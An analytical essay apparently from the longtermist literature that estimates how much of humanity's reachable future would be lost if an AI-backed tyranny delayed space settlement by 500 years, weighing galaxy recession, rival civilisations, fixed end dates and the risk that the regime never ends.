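Suppose people could have settled a region one billion light years in radius, travelling at nearly the speed of light, with a rival approaching from every side at the same speed. If people leave 500 years late, each rival covers an extra 500 light years before they set out. The two sides then split the remaining distance equally, so the border ends up 250 light years closer to Earth. The radius shrinks by 0.25 parts in a million, and the volume by three times as much, or 0.75 parts in a million.

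That is about eight times the share that would be lost to recession in a universe without rivals. But the domain is much smaller, with just under 4 million galaxies at the density Ord uses, so the delay loses about three galaxies, compared with some 1,600 without rivals. Rivals would presumably use the galaxies they gained, so whether anything of value is lost depends on how the rivals use them.

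As with recession, the speed of travel barely affects the share. As long as everyone travels at the same speed, the share lost to a 500-year delay is roughly 750 years divided by the time until the meeting. That is about 4 parts in a million if the meeting comes in 200 million years, and a tenth of that if it comes in 2 billion. A closer neighbour would mean a larger loss. In one of the scenarios that Hanson and colleagues simulate, there is a 1% chance of a meeting within 6 million years. If the meeting came at 6 million years, a 500-year delay would lose about one part in 8,000 of the territory on that side.

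This model is very speculative and infers the distribution of civilisations partly from a single example. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) agrees with parts of it but questions the assumption that expanding civilisations are highly visible. Ord describes how such a civilisation could stay hidden by settling each galaxy but delaying any conspicuous activity there until the light from it could no longer overtake the civilisation's expanding border. The delay would waste little energy if starlight is only a small part of the energy available.

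If civilisations can expand quietly, the empty sky is much weaker evidence of how fast they travel, as Hanson and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate for delay would still hold, because in their model the time until civilisations meet does not depend on how fast they expand.

The calculation also assumes that borders stay where the two sides meet. If the stronger side could conquer the weaker, a head start might be worth far more than a thin shell of galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues expect large civilisations to be almost evenly matched when they meet, since both would have reached the limits of technology and would have nearly identical resources. A delay of five hundred years out of several hundred million would hardly change that. They add that the accelerating expansion of space could eventually keep the two sides apart.

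### Is there a general limit on the cost of delay?

Examining the losses one by one can't rule out a faster one that everyone has overlooked. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to doubt that one exists in a 2013 blog post, *Astronomical Waste*, which shares Bostrom's title. He argued that because the universe is at least 10 billion years old, its accessible value is very unlikely to be shrinking by more than about one part in 10 billion a year.

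If a natural process had destroyed a millionth of the remaining value every year since the universe began, then after 10 billion years the fraction left would have more than four thousand zeros after the decimal point. It would be a remarkable coincidence for humanity to appear just in time for the last trace. A process that has run since the universe began and has still left plenty behind is probably slow. The encyclopedia entry on astronomical waste at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, repeats this argument and finds that the expansion of space and the burning of stars both seem slow enough to fit it.

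Christiano's limit allows a loss of 5 parts in 100 million over 500 years. That is too low as an exact ceiling, since recession alone causes nearly twice that loss. In the example with rivals on every side, the loss is 1.5 parts in a billion per year, or 15 times the limit. That loss depends on the time until the borders meet, which can be much shorter than the age of the universe. Christiano's argument is better taken as a rough expectation about natural processes that have been running all along. It gives little information about a process that started recently or has yet to start.

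In a race where whoever arrives first keeps everything, a short delay at the wrong moment could lose everything, however slowly the galaxies recede. Aliens could win such a race by reaching Earth before anyone had left it. In the scenario with a 1% chance of a meeting within 6 million years, humanity is expanding too. If people stayed at home, the aliens would need about twice as long to get here, so the 1% chance would apply to the next 12 million years. If that chance is spread evenly over the period, the chance of an arrival in any given 500 years is about 4 in 10 million. Even if an arrival meant losing everything, the expected loss would be similar in size to the loss from shifting borders.

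The more plausible race is between groups of humans. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) finds that when two groups of the same species compete to settle the universe and neither can hide its progress, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. *We can guess what intergalactic war would look like*, a 2026 episode by Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that an early phase of settlement will largely determine who holds what in the long run.

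In a race like this, a group loses by falling behind the others. A tyranny that ruled all of humanity would delay everyone equally, so the 500-year case includes no such loss. But if the regime controlled only the Earth and an independent colony already existed elsewhere, the colonists could use the five centuries to claim the galaxies. The people on Earth might then lose nearly everything they could have had in space, while humanity as a whole lost almost nothing to delay.

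## How can the same delay be an enormous loss and a tiny fraction?

With a 500-year delay, people lose about one part in 10 million of the starlight they could otherwise have collected. Counted in lives, as Bostrom does, the loss is more than ten trillion for every second of delay. Both figures can be correct, because the first is a relative loss and the second is an absolute one. Which one should guide a decision depends on what we are weighing the delay against.

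### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Local Group, contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He then estimates in two ways how many people each star could support.

The low estimate is 10<sup>23</sup> people in the supercluster at a time, assuming ten billion biological humans per star. If each lives for a century, or about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, every second of delay means about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds down to "over 10<sup>13</sup>".

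The high estimate assumes minds that run on computers. Bostrom supposes that one star could power 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second and that a human brain performs at most 10<sup>17</sup>. One star could then support 10<sup>25</sup> minds, and the supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If each mind lives for a century, the loss is roughly 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second of delay.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković had already published an even higher figure in 2002, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. He started from the entropy that stars produce as their light escapes into space, since a civilisation could have used that light's energy to process information. He assumed that it would do so with 10% efficiency, and that a human being amounts to 10<sup>23</sup> bits. On those assumptions, each century of delay means losing 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> lifetimes, 500 million times Bostrom's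 high estimate.

Bostrom calls the assumption behind this figure "radically unconservative", because no known technology could use the energy nearly that efficiently. The allowance of 10<sup>23</sup> bits per person also looks small, since a brain that performs 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second would exhaust it in 12 days if each operation used up one bit.

### Delay compared with direct harm

Five hundred years is about 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds. Even at the low rate of 10<sup>13</sup> lives a second, a 500-year delay therefore results in about 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> lost lives.

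Suppose the regime rules ten billion people at any one time. Over 500 years that makes 5 trillion person-years, or 50 billion lives of a century each. The delay prevents about three trillion times that many lives. Without Bostrom's rounding, the ratio would be ten trillion, the number of stars in the supercluster, because he assumes ten billion people around every star and the regime rules ten billion around one.

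Life under the regime could not plausibly be bad enough to close that gap. Even if each year of it cancelled out a thousand good years elsewhere, the delay would still be about three billion times as large a loss. The comparison assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this an undemanding assumption, since a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably also provide minimally good conditions. Many people will object that this arithmetic slights the victims, because it weighs the suffering of actual people against the absence of people who will never exist and so cannot miss anything.

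### Why Bostrom and Ord don't recommend haste

Bostrom argues that whether humanity ever expands into space matters more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might change the date by only years or decades. He therefore rejects the idea that anyone who wants to do the most good should accept almost any sacrifice to speed up technology, even if a second's delay means ten trillion fewer lives.

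His reasoning holds whether the future contains a billion lives or 10<sup>50</sup>. Let *V* be the value of the whole future if things go well. A delay that forfeits a share *f* of that value loses *f* × *V*, and a change that lowers the chance of reaching that future by *p* has an expected loss of *p* × *V*. Both losses are multiples of *V*, so the one with the larger fraction is larger whatever *V* is. The same applies to a lasting drop in quality. If people permanently achieve a share *q* less than they would have, the loss is *q* × *V*.

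In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord develops this into a general method. He draws a curve of the value humanity achieves at each moment, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An earlier start shifts the curve to the left, a delay shifts it to the right, and a lasting improvement in quality stretches it upwards. These changes can often be compared as percentages. For a civilisation lasting a million years, Ord estimates that bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

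We can also estimate the fraction lost much more precisely than the number of lives lost. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, reports that Bostrom later put the number of lives that could ever exist at no less than 10<sup>35</sup> if they are all biological, and 10<sup>58</sup> if some are digital. The number of lives lost to a 500-year delay differs by 23 orders of magnitude depending on which figure is used, but the share of reachable galaxies lost is 9 parts in 100 million either way.

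The absolute size of the loss matters when a delay is compared with a harm that doesn't grow with the size of the future. The suffering of ten billion people under a tyranny is equally bad whether their descendants settle a billion galaxies or none. Comparing it with a delay requires measuring the loss from the delay in the same units, so *V* no longer cancels. Suppose that a year under the regime is as bad as an ordinary year of life is good. The regime then does 5 trillion person-years of harm. Losing 9 parts in 100 million of the future is worse than that only if the future would have held more than about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> years of life. Bostrom's lower bound for the accessible universe, 10<sup>34</sup> years, exceeds this threshold by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. A billion people living on Earth for another billion years would fall short by a factor of about 56.

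As a fraction of 10<sup>34</sup> years of life, the loss from the delay is 9 parts in 10<sup>8</sup> and the loss from direct harm is 5 parts in 10<sup>22</sup>. The delay is still the larger loss, but it no longer looks large enough to justify a gamble with the other 99.99999%.

Absolute quantities also matter when two options offer the same chance of an equally good future. Suppose two plans for overthrowing the regime carry equal risks and would lead to equally good governments, but one takes a year longer and spares a million lives. The extra year also puts three more galaxies out of reach, on average. Someone who simply adds up well-being would have to prefer the faster plan, even though three galaxies are a tiny share of 20 billion. But few real choices are this evenly matched. If the slower plan also made a stable government even slightly more likely, that would outweigh losing such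 a small fraction of the galaxies. Ord therefore holds that the relative scale of the loss is what matters for most purposes, though not all.

### Lost resources and lost time

During a delay, galaxies recede out of reach and stars burn fuel, and those resources are lost for good. Ćirković counts the loss this way, asking how much of the supercluster's energy is wasted before a future civilisation arrives to use it. He also warns that excessive caution about settling space could forfeit a "substantial fraction" of all the experience that humanity could have had. His huge number of lost lifetimes doesn't support that warning. If stars waste one part in 10 to 30 billion of their future light each year, a century of delay wastes at most one part in 100 million. Only a delay of hundreds of millions of years or more would lose a substantial fraction.

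Bostrom's rate measures lost time instead. It is the number of lives that would fit into one second of a fully settled supercluster. Nobody could have lived those lives during the tyranny, because the Virgo cluster, at the heart of the supercluster, is about 50 million light years away, and settlers who left today would need at least 50 million years to get there. If they leave 500 years late, they do everything 500 years late. This reduces the total number of lives only if the supercluster stops supporting life at a fixed date, because settlers then have 500 fewer years there.

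Ord's framework gives the size of this loss. With a fixed end date, a delay of *D* years costs about

(*v*<sub>end</sub> − *v*<sub>now</sub>) × *D*

where *v*<sub>now</sub> is the value humanity achieves per year at present and *v*<sub>end</sub> is the value it achieves per year just before the end. In effect, the delay adds *D* years at the present level and removes *D* years at the final level. If the final level is ten trillion times the present one, the present level hardly matters.

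The end date does not appear in this formula, so a 500-year delay removes 500 years of a full supercluster whether it would have lasted another hundred million years or another ten billion. That loss is enormous, but it is a tiny fraction of either future, and the fraction is a hundred times smaller in the longer one.

The share lost also depends on how quickly people spread. If they reach their full extent early and stay there until the end date, *T* years from now, each year adds the same value. A delay of *D* years then loses *D*/*T* of the total.

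If settlement instead spreads outwards at a steady speed for the whole period, the settled volume grows with the cube of the time since departure, and the total value over those years grows with the fourth power. A late start leaves *T* − *D* years for settlement instead of *T*, so people achieve (1 − *D*/*T*)<sup>4</sup> of the value possible without the delay. For short delays the loss is about 4*D*/*T*. This is four times the loss with constant use, because the delay in effect removes the final years, when the settled sphere is biggest and each year is worth about four times the average.

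These are the shares for a delay of 500 years. The examples of end dates draw on Newberry, apart from the first.

| End date | What might set it | Loss with constant use (*D*/*T*) | Loss with a growing sphere (4*D*/*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | Extinction risk of 1% per century | 5% | 20% |
| 1 million years | Typical lifespan of a species | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 1 billion years | End of life on Earth | 5 in 10 million | 2 in a million |
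| 10 billion years | Twice the Sun's remaining life | 5 in 100 million | 2 in 10 million |

The last column is the rougher one. In the top row, the approximation slightly overstates the loss, which is 18.5%. The formula also assumes that stars are spread evenly. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds a similar model of steady settlement but has to treat the Milky Way separately, because stars are much denser there than in the supercluster as a whole. At nearly the speed of light, settlers would reach the far edge of the Milky Way in about 130,000 years. They would then find few new stars until they reached the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Over a million years, the constant-use figure is therefore more accurate. Over 10 billion years, the expansion of space slows the settlers down, as Tarsney acknowledges, which raises the loss by about 30%.

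The end dates are doubtful for people who have left the Earth. Newberry points out that the lifespans of other mammal species are weak evidence of how long a species living around many stars will last, and that nearly all known natural catastrophes affect only one planet. The end of star formation, about ten trillion years from now, might be a more natural limit. If use were constant until then, a 500-year delay would lose 5 parts in 100 billion of the total.

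Each year, one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable galaxies recedes out of reach. At a constant rate of use, lost time is therefore a greater loss than lost galaxies only if the end comes within 5.5 billion years.

A civilisation that lives on starlight can use the light only as the stars emit it, so 500 years of missed light and 500 years of missed life are the same loss and should not be added together. In a footnote, Ord makes a related distinction between a newly settled place that provides a continuing stream of value, as a home or a source of starlight, and one that provides a fixed stock of materials to use once. If a place provides a stock, the value gained each year depends on how much new territory people reach that year, not on how much they already hold. The loss from a delay is then about 3*D*/*T* instead of 4*D*/*T*.

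### If the end moves with the start

A civilisation might not end on a fixed date. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, distinguishes ends with outside causes from those that people bring on themselves. An asteroid or the death of the Sun would come on the same date however advanced humanity was. But a civilisation could also sink under accumulated bureaucracy, run out of resources too soon, or invent a technology that destroys it. If such an end comes after a certain amount of development, a 500-year standstill postpones it by 500 years too.

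Ord's essay is about whether faster progress is good. He argues that if all progress comes a year earlier and the end does too, we have only skipped a year. He compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song. A tyranny would instead add a track at the beginning, probably a dreadful one, and the rest of the album would then play in full.

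In this case, humanity's expansion happens later but lasts just as long, and the 500 years under the regime are added to humanity's total time. If most lives under the regime are miserable, the harm to its subjects is a much larger part of the total loss than it seemed on Bostrom's count. If most are still worth living, the standstill adds a little to the total value of the future. Galaxies would keep receding during the delay, so the loss of resources would remain.

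Ord doesn't settle which kind of end is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. For a civilisation in space, the answer depends largely on its source of energy. If it needs shining stars, it will end when they burn out, however late it starts. If it can live on stored matter, which keeps nearly all its energy after the stars burn out, it can last about as long whenever it starts. Bostrom's rate per second would then greatly overstate the loss from a delay, and the share of galaxies and matter lost would be a better measure. Giving each kind of end an even chance would halve the expected loss of time.

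### What if the future is short?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the future may be worth far less than Bostrom and others suppose. He disputes the claim that work to prevent existential catastrophes has astronomical value, but his models are also relevant to delay.

*High risk, low reward* begins with Ord's simple model, in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20% per century, close to some well-known estimates for the present century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

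If this model includes a delay of five centuries that carry the usual risk but produce nothing of value, the share of the future lost is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>5</sup>, the chance that extinction comes before the delay ends.

| Risk per century | Value of the future without the delay | Share lost | Quantity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 67% | 2.7 centuries |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 4.9% | 4.9 centuries |
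| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 0.5% | 5.0 centuries |

A higher risk makes the delay a larger share of the future only by making the future smaller. The amount lost never exceeds five centuries' worth of value, and it falls as the risk rises.

Even this loss occurs only if humanity risks extinction during the delay, and the 500-year case assumes that humanity survives the regime. If the risk per century stays constant, the survivors can expect as long a future as people who never had a tyrant. Their expected end date is 500 years later, so they lose no time.

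Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the same reasoning to estimates of how many people will ever live. One published estimate allows for 10<sup>36</sup> future lives if humanity fills the Milky Way. A 20% risk of extinction per century reduces that to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a risk of 0.1% reduces it to 10<sup>28</sup>. He also questions Tarsney's assumption that settlers would travel at a tenth of the speed of light. If they spend a thousand years building up each colony before moving on to the next star, five light years away, they advance at half a percent of the speed of light. At that speed, which is 20 times slower, they would hold about 8,000 times fewer stars at any given date. A 500-year delay would then mean losing about 8,000 times fewer stars, but the same share of the stars they would otherwise have held.

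Thorstad's most drastic figures come from demography. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and he cites a projection in which they settle at about 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. On that projection, a tyranny that began soon and lasted 500 years could well rule most of the people yet to be born. Its harm to them would then easily outweigh any loss from delayed expansion into space, because hardly anyone would be left to settle there.

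This is weak evidence about a civilisation that can settle other galaxies. The projection extends today's family sizes over many centuries, and Thorstad leaves out digital minds and warns that long-range population forecasts are uncertain. His argument from extinction risk is harder to dismiss. Its main weakness is that it assumes the risk stays constant. Many of the people he criticises believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Thorstad finds little support for this belief. If the belief is right, the future is probably long, and a delay of 500 years is a very small part of it.

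If Thorstad is right and the future is short, Bostrom's figures for lives lost no longer apply. Within 10,000 years, even ships travelling at the speed of light would be less than halfway to the centre of the Milky Way. A delay can lose 10<sup>23</sup> lives in the Virgo Supercluster only if people last long enough to settle it, which means at least 50 million years. A 500-year delay would take no more than about 0.004% of a future that long. It could take a fifth of a future that ended in 10,000 years, but people would not have settled the supercluster by then.

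## How much delay would an AI-backed regime actually cause?

The 500-year case assumes a delay of 500 years. A real regime might cause a shorter delay, a longer one or none, depending on its space policy and on when people would otherwise have begun expanding into space.

### Counting the delay

The delay a regime causes is the date when expansion starts under the regime minus the date when it would have started without it. Expansion starts when ships that can found settlements leave for other stars and galaxies.

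Suppose an AI-backed tyranny takes power in 2040 and falls in 2540, and that a free world would have sent its first ships in 2200. If the regime bans departures but lets engineers keep working, ships can leave as soon as it falls. It has then ruled for 500 years but delayed expansion by only 340, because nobody could have left during the first 160. Other policies give other results:

| What the regime does | First ships leave | Delay |
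|---|---|---|
| Bans departures, allows research | 2540 | 340 years |
| Freezes technology | 2700 | 500 years |
| Freezes technology, and people need a century to recover lost skills | 2800 | 600 years |
| Sends its own ships in 2150 | 2150 | 50 years early |

A plain freeze on research delays expansion by the full 500 years, because people still have 160 years of research ahead of them when the regime falls. A ban on launches delays it by only 340 years, because the research continues under the regime. The ban may set expansion back by even less than that, since ships that leave later could be faster and make up the lost distance.

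### What a regime might do about space

A regime might ban departures to keep settlers from escaping its control. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, suggests that unauthorised space travel and extremely destructive weapons may be the only things the regime would have to prevent reliably.

A regime that ruled the Earth could enforce a ban by guarding the launch sites. Filling orbit with debris would be a cruder method, and *Could space debris block access to outer space* points out that better shielding could protect rockets without adding too much weight. A Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar panels orbiting the Sun, would give its owner far more control. The EA Forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that even a partial swarm would let its owner stop others from leaving for the stars. A ship propelled by a laser beam depends on that beam for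 a long time. The swarm's owner could block the beam during launch, or later when the ship needed it to slow down, making the ship overshoot its destination.

Freezing technology is more drastic, and fewer rulers would have a reason to do it. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that technological progress alone would change an institution's values, so a freeze would appeal mainly to the most cautious rulers. They also suggest a regime might rely on an older kind of AI because its goals are more stable, and hold back research that could produce something better.

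A world regime could freeze economic growth more easily than anyone else, because it would have no rivals. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that countries would find it very hard to stop the growth of a fully automated economy, because any country that allowed it would soon be vastly richer than those that didn't.

The same regime would also have good reasons to expand. According to *How to make the future better*, the solar system offers perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and a country or company that seized it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. A world regime could deny future rivals that chance by seizing the energy first. Distance would not necessarily weaken its control. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that each expedition could carry a perfectly preserved copy of the regime's values, along with a procedure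 for settling differences when colonies met. Once the regime held all the accessible resources in space, it would have little reason to fear people who left.

A tyranny might even expand sooner than a free world. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian regimes would have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth.

The most natural policy for a regime that wants to last seems to be expanding into space while banning everyone else from it, since both the expansion and the ban make the regime safer. It would delay expansion by centuries only if its rulers were content with the Earth or feared change more than rivals. Such rulers are possible, but an AI-backed tyranny would not have them by default.

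### If the regime expands

If the regime itself expands into space, it causes no delay. Its ships reach the galaxies before they recede out of reach, and its colonies can use the stars' light. The outcome may still be very bad, but the loss then comes from how the regime uses its resources rather than from delay.

Some people expect most rulers with secure power to use those resources fairly well. They argue that past tyrants did most of their harm because they feared rivals, wanted other people's land and labour, or believed flattering officials. A ruler with loyal and honest AI would have none of these problems. He could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and he would have centuries to reconsider his early decisions. Since most people care at least a little about others, the typical result would be good.

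Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) examines an economic version of this argument. A person's selfish wants level off as he gets richer, while his wish to do good might not. With enough wealth, even someone with a weak wish to do good would then spend nearly everything on it. But some selfish wants may never level off, such as a desire to own ever more galaxies. A ruler might also have sincere but mistaken ideals and fill the universe with temples. He might learn what is valuable and not care, or avoid learning it to keep his preferences as they are.

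Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that people who seize world power are likely to be more sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic than average. It adds that moral progress often depends on having to answer critics, which a dictator would not have to do.

The optimistic argument gives a fair reason to expect a secure ruler to be less cruel than an insecure one. It gives a much weaker reason to expect him to use billions of galaxies nearly as well as anyone could, and no ruler has ever had enough power to test the argument. If he used everything even 1% worse than a free civilisation would have, the loss would equal that from a delay of about 50 million years.

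A successor government could not easily undo the expansion. The probes described in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) get their speed from launchers at home and carry only enough fuel to stop once, so they cannot turn round. If the regime's ships travel at 99% of the speed of light and its successor sends a signal 500 years after they leave, the signal will reach them 50,000 years after their launch. Even then, it would work only if the regime had designed the ships to accept new commands.

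A successor's faster ships could overtake the regime's. Suppose the regime's ships travel at 99% of the speed of light, and the successor launches 500 years later at 99.9%. The regime's ships are by then 495 light years ahead, and the gap closes by 0.009 light years a year. The successor's ships catch up after 55,000 years, about 55,000 light years from Earth, or half the width of the Milky Way. They would reach the Andromeda galaxy about 22,000 years before the regime's.

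A fleet that leaves later never catches up with an earlier one travelling at the same speed, but a faster fleet can soon overtake a slow one. For example, ships travelling at 80% of the speed of light that leave 500 years after ships travelling at 50% overtake them after about 670 light years.

The extra speed takes much more fuel and launch energy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a probe that must stop a 30-gram payload from 99% of the speed of light weighs 3.2 kilograms at launch, most of it antimatter fuel. By the same formula, a probe travelling at 99.9% would weigh about 24 kilograms and need about 27 times as much launch energy. Dust would also damage it more.

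Who arrives first matters most if settlers can easily defend what they hold. According to a guess in the EA Forum essay, a star system's defenders would need only about a fifth of the energy that its attackers used. If that is roughly right, the regime's colonies would keep the nearest part of the galaxy and the successor would get nearly everything beyond it. The regime would then survive elsewhere after falling on Earth, which contradicts the assumption that it ends and that delay is its only lasting effect.

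### The earliest feasible launch

The delay also depends on when a free world could start expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg argue on engineering grounds that this could be soon after advanced automation. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. Since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak, they suppose that a 30-gram device could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and whatever else a settlement needs.

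Their plan gets its energy from a Dyson swarm built from the planet Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use the power to mine material, launch it into space and make more panels there. Those panels beam back power for more mining. Each batch of material takes five years to become working panels, but growth is exponential, and the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four.

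The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Reaching a distant galaxy takes longer than reaching a near one but needs no more launch energy. Because some probes will hit dust, the plan is to send two to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99% of the speed of light. The whole launch uses as much energy as the Sun puts out in between about 30 minutes and six hours, depending on the type of rocket that slows the probes down.

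The estimate of hours applies only to tiny devices. With 500-tonne devices, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as a safe upper limit, the launch would need the Sun's entire output for about 940 to 11,400 years. Expansion would then have no single starting date, and a 500-year interruption would pause a very long programme.

Armstrong and Sandberg expect the necessary AI and self-copying machines only "over the next few millennia". Recent work on AI-driven growth suggests much earlier dates. Binder uses US government records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, its physical output would double about every year. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder defends roughly annual doubling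 even under heavy regulation. The first doubling would be slower, because robots and the machine tools needed to build them are scarce, and electricity generation would take about four years to double.

These growth rates give a rough launch date. The world uses about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules of energy a year. Sending Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter-fuelled probes to every reachable galaxy would take about 10<sup>30</sup> joules, including losses in the launchers. To do it within a year, a civilisation would need to double today's energy supply about 31 times, which takes 31 years at one doubling a year and 62 at one every two years. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI that can do all human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. If growth begins on one of those dates and the slow start takes five years, the launch could come between the mid-2060s and about 2120.

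This extrapolates Binder's result far beyond what it covers. After about 13 doublings, energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of the growth would have to happen in space, and nobody has built a factory there. But AI would probably invent better methods long before then, and the first few probes could leave much earlier than the full fleet.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* reaches similar dates by a different method. It expects construction of a Dyson swarm to start between 2035 and 2060 and take 20 to 60 years, so the swarm would be finished between 2055 and 2120. Its author calls the construction time a subjective opinion. One reader calculated that machines that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, while another objected that most of the technology doesn't exist and that the groups working on it are short of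 money. The agreement between the two estimates is weak support for either, because both assume that capable AI arrives within a few decades.

If a free world could have launched in 2100 instead of 2200, the regime that bans departures from 2040 to 2540 delays expansion by 440 years. If ships would have taken another 3,000 years to develop, the ban causes no delay. A freeze on technology for the same period causes a 500-year delay in both cases.

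### Would a free world wait too?

A free world might not expand into space as soon as it could. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord recommends a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take time to work out what to do with the universe, and only then act on the answer.

The EA Forum essay supports this idea for two reasons. First, people do not yet know what consciousness is or which moral theory is right, and settling the universe before finding out could waste most of its resources. Second, dispersed settlement could be dangerous. If one star system in a million would someday start a disaster capable of destroying a galactic civilisation, by accident or on purpose, then a billion independent systems would make such a disaster almost certain. The essay gives about 60% odds that such dangers are real and, if settlement is uncoordinated,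 inevitable.

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space. Forethought worries that the first division of those resources could become permanent. A finders-keepers rule would give nearly everything to whoever is most powerful at the time, and an auction would give it to the richest. A delay would give people time to choose a better rule. Forethought also suggests that treaties on space resources should lapse unless governments renew them.

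The delay a tyranny causes depends on whether a free world would have waited before expanding, and on what the regime's successors do. Suppose a free world would have spent 2040 to 2540 in a long reflection and then launched, but a regime rules for those years instead. If its successors launch at once, the regime has caused no delay, but they launch without having done the reflection. If they reflect for 500 years first, they launch in 3040, and the regime has delayed expansion by the full 500 years.

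### A chosen pause and an imposed one

A 500-year delay loses 9 parts in 100 million of the reachable galaxies whether it comes from a long reflection or a tyranny, because galaxies recede at the same rate whoever governs the Earth. Anyone who considers that loss minor for a reflection must therefore consider it minor for a tyranny. Someone who condemns a tyranny mainly for the galaxies it lost should object just as strongly to an equally long reflection, unless the reflection would improve the use of the remaining galaxies by at least 9 parts in 100 million.

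Supporters of a long reflection think the delay is worthwhile because they expect far more improvement than that, but they have no reason to expect it from a regime that suppresses debate. People who choose a pause can also end it when they have learned enough or if waiting turns out to be dangerous, while a tyrant's subjects have to wait until the regime falls. And most of the harm of a tyranny falls on the people who live under it. One can therefore consistently think that the delay does little harm in both cases and that the tyranny is terrible.

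The contrast is less clear for enforcement. A pause has to bind everyone, because nobody can recall ships that have left. Binder expects that under any ban on automated growth "someone would say yes" to the robots, and people would be similarly tempted to break a ban on settlement. The EA Forum essay gives a 20% chance that someone could pass off the early stages of a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining, though not for long. By its estimate, a rival who noticed after four years would have to invest about 80 times the original sum to catch up. A centuries-long ban would therefore need close surveillance of industry throughout the solar system and an authority strong enough to stop any violator. That authority would have much of what a tyrant needs, and renewal dates would help only if it obeyed when people voted to end the ban.

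A civilisation might avoid choosing between leaving and reflecting by sending probes first and deciding later what they should do. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes small spacecraft that would build an industrial base on arrival, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Light travels slightly faster than the probes, so instructions sent later could catch up with them. If the probes kept up 99% of the speed of light, people at home could deliberate for about 165 million years and their instructions would still reach the farthest ones.

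However, the probes would have to remain loyal and inactive for billions of years, and they would obey whoever controlled the transmitter and its codes. A free world that sent them would be creating the most valuable prize in history for a future tyrant to seize, which a ban on settlement would prevent.

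## Is the delay a larger cost than the chance that the regime never ends?

The 500-year case sets aside permanence risk, the chance that the regime never falls. We can compare this risk with the delay by stating both as shares of the whole future.

### The break-even risk

A 500-year delay loses a share *f*, about 9 parts in 100 million, of the reachable galaxies. Suppose the chance that the regime is permanent is *p*, and that a permanent regime would forfeit a share *L* of the future. The expected loss from permanence is then *p* × *L*, which exceeds the loss from delay when

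*p* > *f* / *L*

A regime that kept everyone on Earth until humanity died out would forfeit nearly everything, so *L* would be close to 1. The break-even chance that the regime never ends is then about 1 in 11 million. Anyone who thinks the delay is the larger loss has to be more than 99.99999% sure that the regime will fall.

A permanent regime might lose less if it expanded into space. If it achieved 99% of what a free civilisation could, *L* would be 1% and the break-even risk would be 1 in 110,000. If most lives under it were worse than no life at all, *L* would be greater than 1 and the break-even risk would be below 1 in 11 million.

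The break-even risk also depends on how we measure the cost of delay. This table sets *L* to 1 and assumes a constant rate of resource use wherever there is a fixed end date.

| Source of the loss | Share lost in 500 years | Break-even permanence risk |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies receding out of reach | 9 in 100 million | 1 in 11 million |
| Fixed end in 1 billion years | 5 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
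| Rival civilisations met in 200 million years | 4 in a million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Fixed end in 1 million years | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fixed end in 10,000 years | 5% | 1 in 20 |

The break-even risk is the chance of the regime never ending at which the expected loss from permanence equals the loss from delay. It reaches a few per cent only if the future is very short. Any lasting damage that remained after the regime fell would count in the same way as permanence.

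The same reasoning applies to a resistance movement that could end the regime a century early but might start a war that kills everyone. The galaxies saved would justify at most a 1 in 55 million risk of such a war. But if the regime had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming permanent during that century, preventing this would justify a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000.

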